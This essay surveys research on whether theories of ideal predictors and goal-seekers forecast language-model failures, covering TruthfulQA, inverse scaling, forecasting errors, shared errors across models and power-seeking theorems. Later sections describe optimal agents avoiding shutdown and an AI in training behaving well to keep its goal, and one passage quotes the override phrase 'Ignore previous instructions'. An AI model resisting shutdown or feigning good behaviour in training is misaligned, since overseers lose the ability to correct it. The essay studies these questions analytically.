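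The theory already includes training frequency, so explaining failures by frequency challenges only the claim that next-token prediction is responsible. The journal version acknowledges that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks, and that any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences. The experiments therefore don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. This hardly matters for forecasting, since all the models in question learned mostly by predicting text.

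A more serious rival is the number of steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, with all 25 possible shifts. They could then separate three influences:

- Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again from 20 to 25, because a model can undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward. This is what you would expect if every step carries some risk of error.
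- It jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most steps but is the most common.
- It also depended heavily on the answer, with GPT-4 ranging from 26% to 70% as the hidden word became more probable.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the task used numbers instead of letters. It could do the arithmetic but couldn't reliably apply it to letters.

The size of these effects depends partly on the scoring, because a seven-letter word counts as right only if every letter is right. If errors are independent, 26% accuracy per word corresponds to about 82% per letter, and 70% corresponds to about 95%. A modest difference per letter therefore becomes a large one per word, and the ratio would be larger still for a 20-letter word (2% against 36%).

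*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on puzzles that are easy but tedious for people and whose difficulty can be adjusted. Every model tested, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when the puzzles were made hard enough. Making a puzzle harder doesn't necessarily change the probability of its answer, so a forecast based only on that probability would miss this kind of failure.

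### Putting the limits back

A rational analysis that leaves out a model's limits describes only ideal behaviour, and the model fails where it falls short of that ideal. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using all three of Marr's levels. The ideal is useful even when a model only roughly approximates it, because it shows which behaviour needs no further explanation. The remaining behaviour, such as the copying errors, needs to be explained by the algorithm or the network's internal parts.

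Ku and colleagues also recommend resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. It is a way to find the best method of reaching an answer when thinking takes time and computation, rather than the best possible answer. They mention one direct use, working out how many tokens a model should use on a question before answering it.

In the Bayes example, suppose each line of reasoning makes the evidence for the right answer ten times stronger but carries a penalty equal to losing one percentage point of accuracy. An ideal reasoner would write two lines if the right answer is as common as its rival and five if it is 1,000 times rarer, and would be right 99% of the time in both cases. The rarity of the right answer would therefore affect the length of its reasoning but not its accuracy.

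Something like this happened with o1, which scored almost the same on common and rare versions of the acronym task but used far more tokens on the rare one. The gap in accuracy should return when a model can't think for as long. With a limit of three lines, the common answer would be right 99.9% of the time and the rare one 50%.

But o1 doesn't match this ideal on ciphers. It spent more tokens on unlikely sentences and still got only 47% of the least likely ones right. Either it stopped too early or its extra reasoning added little evidence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may be biased towards likely text. If so, the lines of reasoning aren't independent evidence, and writing more of them helps less than calculated.

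We could explain any failure by adding some limit to the theory, so we have to measure the limits separately, before the test.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measures these priors by treating a model's preference for an answer as a fixed prior plus the evidence in the prompt, without assuming that the model really works like this. The researchers gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so the answers reveal the prior. All three models clearly preferred some shifts, but the pattern differed between models, which suggests that counting shifts in web text is no substitute for testing the model itself. The strength of the evidence is harder to measure because it depends on how well a model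 reads each kind of input, and the researchers could isolate the prior only by choosing a task whose inputs contained no evidence.

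## Do errors come to resemble the ideal's as models grow stronger?

If training moves models towards an ideal, the errors that the ideal also makes should become more common as models get stronger, and all other errors should become rarer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made this prediction for language models in *TruthfulQA*. They expected errors like GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643, to become rarer. They expected "imitative falsehoods", such as the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, to become more common, because people often write them and a perfect predictor repeats what people write.

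### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They judged the models' answers by hand and counted any answer without a false claim as truthful, including "No comment". The largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) did best, scoring 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access scored 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

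This way of scoring favours models that give little information. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest repeated the superstition. Part of the decline therefore came from larger models giving real answers where smaller ones gave none. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model has to choose an answer, although none did significantly better than guessing.

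The choice of questions is a bigger worry. Lin and colleagues tested 437 questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right. Suppose two equally good models each know half the answers, but different halves. If you throw out every question the first one gets right, it will score 0% on the rest and the second will score 100%. This filtering could make the largest model look worse than the smaller ones even if size made no difference.

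Two checks suggest that filtering doesn't fully explain the trend. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although nobody had filtered the questions against them. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. So the larger models struggled with the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

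The trend has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's team in January 2025, reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models and that scores seemed to improve with size even among base models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two options per question. Base models still did much worse than chat models of the same general ability.

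High scores on these tests don't prove much, though. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-option version is better, but *judging by the cover* reports that six surface features of the answers, such as their length and number of negations, are enough to score 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

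One possible reason a better predictor of text repeats fewer misconceptions is that it makes better use of the prompt. Suppose half of all pages of questions and answers come from quiz books, which give the wrong answer about bulls 2% of the time, and half come from forums, which give it 70% of the time. A model that ignores the rest of the page will be wrong 36% of the time. Now suppose the page starts with ten easy trivia questions, all answered correctly, and quiz books get such questions right 99% of the time and forums 90%. The page is then 2.6 times as likely to come from a quiz book as from a forum, so a perfect predictor would be wrong only 21% of the time. Lin and colleagues' standard prompt was a list of trivia questions.

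Newer base models may also have trained on different text, and so be approaching a different ideal. Both explanations are plausible, but they let the theory fit a curve that goes up, down or both. A proper test would first estimate the perfect predictor's error rate on the same prompt, then check whether models approach it.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Entrants could see how GPT-3 models did on their tasks. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prizes.

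McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes. We can roughly sort the errors by whether a perfect predictor would make them, though they didn't do this.

| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error | Would a perfect predictor make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | 4 | Told to write a quote ending in "heavy", the model completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" | Unlikely, since people who write such an instruction usually follow it |
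| Imitation of human errors | 1 | The model rejects a valid argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet | Yes, if people often reject it too |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | "A beagle is not a type of" gets the answer "dog" | Unlikely |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | 2 | The model judges a bet by how it turned out, because every sensible bet in the examples also paid off | Possibly, since the examples fit both rules |

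Only the imitation task clearly fits the prediction, and the evidence from it is poor. Small models accepted the argument about John nearly every time and larger ones almost never did, but two versions of GPT-4 got nearly everything right. An error that the ideal model makes shouldn't disappear as models improve. Crowd workers, who could look things up, also agreed with the valid answer 98.8% of the time, so people may not make this mistake often enough for models to learn it. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a growing preference for "No" would have produced the same drop in accuracy.

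Meanwhile, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on the quotes, which a perfect predictor should get right. On these two tasks, at least, the stronger model's errors changed in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

### Curves that turn back up

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. When they included this model, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one.

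Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that gets in the way of the real one. In the beagle question, suppose a model understands the format with probability f and, if it does, notices the word "not" with probability n. If it doesn't understand the format, it guesses between the two options. Then

accuracy = f × n + (1 − f)/2.

A weak model with f = 0 scores 50%, a medium one with f = 0.9 and n = 0.2 scores 23%, and a strong one with f = 1 and n = 0.95 scores 95%. Both skills improve throughout, but accuracy falls before it rises. On this account the decline is a stage on the way to the ideal, and we can't tell whether or when accuracy will start to rise from the falling part of the curve without measuring the two skills separately.

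The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest, which had a billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on all four remaining tasks. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size almost always got the argument about John right.

Newer models reason before answering by default, and they now do well on most of the contest's tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy was mostly near-perfect or improved with longer reasoning.

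Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. An ideal reasoner would never lose accuracy this way, because it could ignore any thought that didn't help. In one task, the model learns that you have an apple and an orange, reads irrelevant probability puzzles, and has to say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason and the prompt had five distractions, its accuracy was 70% with its shortest reasoning and 30% with its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

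Both projects looked for failures, so their results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The results also show that a stronger model can stop making an old error and still make a new one of much the same kind.

### Which ideal is a chat model approaching?

Post-training changes the target from the perfect predictor to an ideal assistant or a perfect goal-seeker. If raters penalise superstitions in a chat model's answers, the prediction for TruthfulQA reverses, and stronger chat models should repeat fewer superstitions.

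In the contest, post-training didn't always help. On a task that asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including their typos, larger models tended to correct the typos. The problem was worse in models with post-training, even though developers had trained them to follow instructions. Those models were also among the most likely to make mistakes when a sentence to be copied contained a command, such as "Ignore previous instructions". But post-training may have helped on a task that asked models to break a repeating pattern.

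Comparing a small old chat model with a large new one therefore mixes two changes, size and target. To separate them, researchers need a small and a large model from the same family, each with and without post-training.

### Forecasts of growth that stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, made this comparison as part of a larger study. They asked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then change course. For each forecast, a model gave five numbers, including a p90, the value it gave the outcome a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers scored the whole forecast against the outcome and checked how the scores correlated with the models' general ability, measured by an index of many benchmarks. A correlation of +1 would mean that stronger models always forecast better, and −1 that they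 always forecast worse.

Merrill and colleagues first found the problem in forecasts about a computer strategy game similar to Civilization. The correlation was +0.67 for the nearest forecasts and −0.42 for the most distant ones.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. Infections grew exponentially until a public health measure, starting on a day between 70 and 149, cut transmission by 30–70%. Models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Stronger models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between model strength and forecast performance. In a control, where the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61. The researchers call the control's result null in an appendix, but either way stronger models didn't do worse, so a sudden drop isn't enough to cause the problem. The researchers didn't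 test fast growth that never stops, though stronger models would presumably do well there, since their bold forecasts would be right.

The pattern also appeared in real data:

| Data | Correlation between ability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, forecast from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
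| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 (not significant) |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three because they knew that the growth had ended. A good forecaster can lose to a worse one on such a test. Suppose fast growth continues half the time. Someone who knows this will allow for both possibilities. If the test contains only cases where growth stopped, they will do worse than someone who never expects it to continue.

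The measles data partly addresses this objection because it includes all 1,339 state-seasons with good enough records, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. But each series starts at the late-summer low and runs past the peak, so every outbreak rises and falls. Anyone who knew the numbers described measles would expect the fall, but the models were given only 12 unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues added a sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. Much of the effect in the measles data therefore seems to come from the missing label.

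Labels didn't always help. Naming the country and start date for COVID-19 changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the country in the hyperinflation data made no difference. When asked directly, the models identified these crises in 46 of 48 questions. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

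### Where the error sits

The error is concentrated in the p90, the 90th percentile of the forecast. Stronger models raised it to follow the growth, but left the low end of their forecasts about where weaker models put it. Yet the higher p90 was better calibrated. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the average model's p90, when 90% should have, and stronger models came closer to 90%.

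A p90 can be better in this sense and still score worse because the penalty grows with the distance between the p90 and the outcome. The penalty is 0.9 times the difference if the outcome is above the p90, and 0.1 times the difference if it is below. Suppose ten outbreaks all end at 500 cases. One model gives a p90 of 400 every time, which is always too low, and its average penalty is 90. Another gives 600 nine times and 100,000 once. All ten outcomes fall below its p90, but its average penalty is about 1,000, almost all of it from the forecast of 100,000.

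This also explains why stronger models did better on yes/no questions, such as whether cases will exceed some number. On the measles data, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds spread across the range of actual outcomes, and stronger models did better at every one. Their errors must lie mostly above that range, at numbers few outbreaks reached. Whether this makes them worse forecasters depends on how the forecasts are used. A stronger model would be better for answering an ordinary yes/no question, but its wild p90s would mislead someone planning for the worst case.

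### Size and post-training

To compare models within a family, Merrill and colleagues used the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model continued the list of numbers ten times for each of 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series.

| Model | Median error 210 days ahead, epidemics | Median error, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 5.3 |
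| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Nothing similar happened in forecasts 16 days ahead or on straight lines. The experiment can't show which part of post-training caused this, because Meta released only the finished models.

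Among ten OpenAI models, the correlation in the strategy game was −0.80, so differences between companies don't explain the result. Limited reasoning probably doesn't either, although most of the experiments with real and simulated series kept reasoning to a minimum. When Merrill and colleagues let three strong models reason longer about the measles data, the models' long-range scores barely changed.

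No theory of the ideal seems to have predicted any of this. A perfect predictor of epidemics would have the best possible average score, because no forecast beats the true probabilities under this scoring rule. A perfect predictor of text might continue the growth if unlabelled lists of growing numbers mostly come from textbook exercises, but this explanation comes after the fact and wouldn't explain why post-training, which moves a model away from pure prediction, makes things worse.

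The easier-task explanation fits better, since spotting exponential growth is easier than judging when it will end. It implies that the curve should turn up again for strong enough models. Merrill and colleagues saw no sign of this up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the strongest models they tested were among the worst affected.

### Do strong models make the same mistakes as each other?

If models are all approaching one ideal, they should become more like each other, including in their mistakes. We can't measure this by counting how often two models agree, because accurate models agree more often just by being right.

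Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. With four options and two models that are each right 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 81.3%. If the models agree on 86% of questions, κ is 0.25. For two models that are each right half the time, chance agreement is 33.3%, and agreeing on 50% of questions gives the same κ.

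Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two collections of hard multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. κ rose with the models' accuracy, and the trend was stronger in post-trained models. A non-transformer design didn't seem to make models much more diverse, and harder questions raised κ only slightly.

The κ measure uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so two identical models that give 25% to each of four options get a κ of zero. Models could therefore score as more alike only because they became more confident. Goel and colleagues report the same trend with other measures, so confidence probably doesn't explain all of it.

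Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, against 33% for random wrong answers, and 42% among 349 models on another, against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but more accurate models also agreed more after controlling for this. The regression on the first leaderboard predicts that two models from different companies will agree on 74% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The effect was much smaller on the second leaderboard, at 45% against 39%.

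More recent studies also find that models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 among people. Forecasting is an awkward test, however, because two perfect forecasters would always give the same probability, so their errors would have a correlation of 1.

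### Reasons other than convergence

Models could share mistakes because they learned from many of the same web pages, or from each other's output. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though no connection between the two models has been publicly stated. This overlap looks more like the result of a shared origin than of two models separately approaching an ideal.

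Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so any two models that answer a question wrongly are likely to choose the same option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. It counts two models as unusually alike only if they agree more often than that estimate.

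Mistakes in the answer key could also produce the trend. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and every model gives the true answer to these. Two weak models are also both wrong on 300 other questions and give the same wrong answer on 100 of them, so they agree on 120 of 320 shared "errors", or 38%. Two strong models are both wrong on only 30 others and give the same wrong answer on 10, so they agree on 30 of 50, or 60%. The strong models look more alike, but each pair agrees on a third of the questions that both models really got wrong.

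Even if models' errors really are converging, they may not be converging on the ideal's. The errors could become more alike because the models share a limitation, such as the way transformers keep track of position. To show that the errors are approaching the ideal's, researchers would have to check whether the shared wrong answer is the one people write most often.

A better test would separate misconceptions from invented facts. Two copies of a perfect predictor that repeat the misconception about which color angers bulls will both say "red", while two copies of the best learner from finite data that each invent a birthday for the same unknown person will almost never choose the same date. So if models are approaching these ideals, they should agree more and more on misconceptions as they grow stronger, but still hardly at all on invented facts. This prediction applies only to short questions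 with fixed answers, since on long tasks a model may not even repeat its own errors from one attempt to the next.

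## Do theories of perfect goal-seekers predict how AI agents fail?

An agent that pursues its goal perfectly never makes a mistake. If it does something its developers didn't want, it has the wrong goal, and it will usually do the same thing again in the same situation. Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from an agent like this. Real agents also lose track of what they were doing, misread instructions and break things for no reason. How well the theory predicts their failures depends on which sort of failure is more common, and on whether this changes as agents get stronger.

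### Why most goals favour avoiding shutdown

The best-known theorems about perfect goal-seekers come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper models the world as a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The theorems concern which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

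Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or carry on and settle in one of three other states. The four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Shutdown is worth the most in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and the optimal agent avoids it in the other 18. With 999 other states to settle in, the optimal agent avoids shutdown in 99.9% of the orders.

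The general result covers every way of reassigning any reward function's rewards to the states. If the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first set of outcomes as the second. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

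They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, V* is the most reward the agent could collect from there on, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose one of two states and stay there gets the larger of two random numbers, so its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

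Optimal agents don't always seek power, so the theorems aren't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The second route is optimal twice as often, because the first is a detour for most goals.

Another example in the paper shows how a weaker agent could differ from the ideal. An agent chooses between two corridors. The left one leads to two end states that are easy to find. The right one leads to three, but to reach two of them the agent must pick exactly the right action out of an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more power in the right corridor (3/4 against 2/3), while a weaker agent that will never find those two states has less power there (1/2 against 2/3). If both seek power, the perfect agent goes right and the weaker one goes left. Both would still avoid shutdown, which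 leaves either of them with one state.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they hadn't proved a superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected their main conclusions to generalise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that the decision-maker is retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing its settings can redirect it towards other outcomes, as swapping the rewards redirects an optimal agent. Retargetable decision-makers include any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

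The theorems count reward functions, and drawing conclusions about the goals of real agents takes a further step. Developers try to choose rewards that make the agent useful rather than assigning them to states at random, and most of the reassignments in the count would produce an agent nobody wanted. Turner and colleagues make this point, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out five challenges to such theorems and questions how much we can learn from them about existential risk from AI.

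### Thought experiments as a guide

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a more general reason to think about ideal agents. AI systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed, simply because they got bigger. If that continues, people who look only at current systems will be surprised repeatedly, so Steinhardt proposes thought experiments as a further guide to future systems.

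One thought experiment assumes that an AI in training is a perfect optimiser with a goal of its own. If it understands that training will change any goal that leads to bad behaviour, its best strategy is to behave well until training ends. Few people would have predicted this failure by studying the image classifiers of 2015.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave rough weights to the different guides: 4 to current machine learning, 3 to complex systems, 2 to thought experiments, and 1.7 in total to six others, including evolution and the economy. Thought experiments therefore get a little under a fifth of the weight. Steinhardt starts out sceptical of a typical thought experiment and stays sceptical of the parts that clash with how neural networks work. This is a good case for using the perfect goal-seeker to produce hypotheses, but a much weaker one for using it to estimate how likely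 they are.

### Trained agents are not optimal policies

Turner later rejected this use of the theorems. Another researcher had objected in an online exchange that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have babies born knowing vast amounts of information, and that this does not help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time but later called that disagreement a serious error.

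*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which Turner published in March 2024, made a broader objection. Reinforcement learning uses reward as a signal to adjust the agent's parameters, making whatever the agent just did more or less likely. The agent doesn't have to represent reward at all, let alone want it, but people often assume that it wants reward. Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of this confusion.

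One well-known agent learned to play a platform game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Its policy wasn't optimal for its reward function, so Turner's point holds. But the agent was still competently pursuing something its developers hadn't intended. The objection therefore weakens predictions about which goal an agent will have more than it weakens the idea that agents have goals.

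Commenters on Turner's post also questioned how long its description of training, as light reinforcement learning on top of a text predictor, would stay accurate. One suspected that developers were already doing a lot of reinforcement learning with feedback on outcomes, for example in coding. The more training selects for finishing tasks, the less obvious it is that the ideal of a perfect goal-seeker is irrelevant.

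### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Agents that fail because they are pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while the failures of agents that can't pursue any goal reliably should vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which of these happens. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in an earlier essay that more intelligent things behave less as if they had a single goal.

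They had a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and a score near 1 means almost all the error comes from inconsistency.

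Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. Hägele and colleagues used several versions of the split. In the simplest, which uses squared errors, five imaginary models would score as follows:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 50% |
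| A 70%, B 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 70% |
| A 70%, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 80% |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 99% |

Whenever the third and fifth models are wrong, they answer B, yet most of their error counts as variance. Error-incoherence equals accuracy for a model that always makes the same mistake. An agent that sabotaged its task in the same way in one attempt out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 99%. So a high score doesn't show that the failures have nothing in common.

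### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- 500 software problems from SWE-bench, which a model solves by working in a code repository until the unit tests pass
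- questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept disconnection

They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of examples in the prompt and made three attempts with each. They let the frontier models (all but Qwen3) express doubt by assigning a probability to each answer.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with how long a model reasoned about a question, for every model and every kind of task. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into shorter and longer halves. Accuracy was similar in both, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

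Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, made every model more accurate and made the errors of all but Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent. This effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's naturally short and long attempts.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. For a given length of reasoning, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on GPQA. Results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 were broadly similar, except that larger Llama 3 models didn't make less consistent errors on the hardest MMLU questions.

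Some of the size effect could come from the measure. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question, and a larger one gets it right 60% of the time and gives that same wrong answer otherwise. Error-incoherence rises from 0% to 60%, although the wrong answers are just as consistent as before. On easy questions, error-incoherence could instead fall with size, because a strong model might fail only where the answer key is wrong, and it would fail there every time. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no errors.

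They also averaged several attempts by o4-mini, using 320 attempts at each GPQA question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. For the fourth model in the table, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and error-incoherence from 80% to 11%. Averaging works for answering questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a database.

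### Training a model to be an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser directly. The optimiser took downhill steps of fixed length towards the lowest point of a mathematical function of four variables, shaped like a long, narrow valley. The researchers generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, wrote every position and step as a string of digits, and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step.

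They then gave each model 4,096 new starting points and had it take 2,048 steps from each, using its own predictions throughout. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster with size than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. For example, if bias² fell from 8 to 1 while variance fell from 2 to 1, total error would fall from 10 to 2, but variance's share would rise from 20% to 50%.

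Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. If large agents are like this, a strong agent's failures would look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But unlike in the other experiments, variance here means the spread of end points across different starting points. The models always chose the most probable token, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical.

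The training data also came from an optimiser with the right objective, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. Hägele and colleagues make a related point about their work as a whole. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the variance and the first gap, but it does not affect the second. If developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the second gap to account for most of the remaining error in strong models. This is quite close to what theories of perfect goal-seekers predict.

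### The critics and the replies

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected to both the measure and the conclusions. RobertM argued that in most of the experiments with model size, errors stayed as consistent or became more consistent as models grew. For instance, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also thought it irrelevant that small models missed the bottom of the valley, since they missed it through lack of ability and not because they were aiming elsewhere.

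RobertM's other example was a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the study's measure, nearly all of its error is incoherent, but the model hardly ever fails, and it isn't clear why the high share of incoherent error should reassure anyone.

Two of the study's co-authors replied in the comments. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for something more like the consistency of errors across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". The other apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the study, saying that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings and that the link with task length was extremely robust. About the tiny-bias example, this co-author said that if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, it wouldn't pursue the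 same one across attempts, so its bad behaviour would be less likely to accumulate.

One of those three settings, a survey, is weak evidence. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Commenters pointed out that the coherence question was about how well a single fixed goal would explain something's behaviour. A large company does badly on this because it has many goals, even if it pursues them competently.

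Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes optimal. The best strategy in rock paper scissors is to choose each move at random, a third of the time. A perfect goal-seeker would do this, so a measure that compares its moves across games would count them as noise.

The finding about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only a few of the possible answers, while a long one could justify any of them. Any model's answers would then vary more after long reasoning, even on the same question. This explanation fits the data as well as the study's own, and testing it would require a way to measure how many answers each length of reasoning can support.

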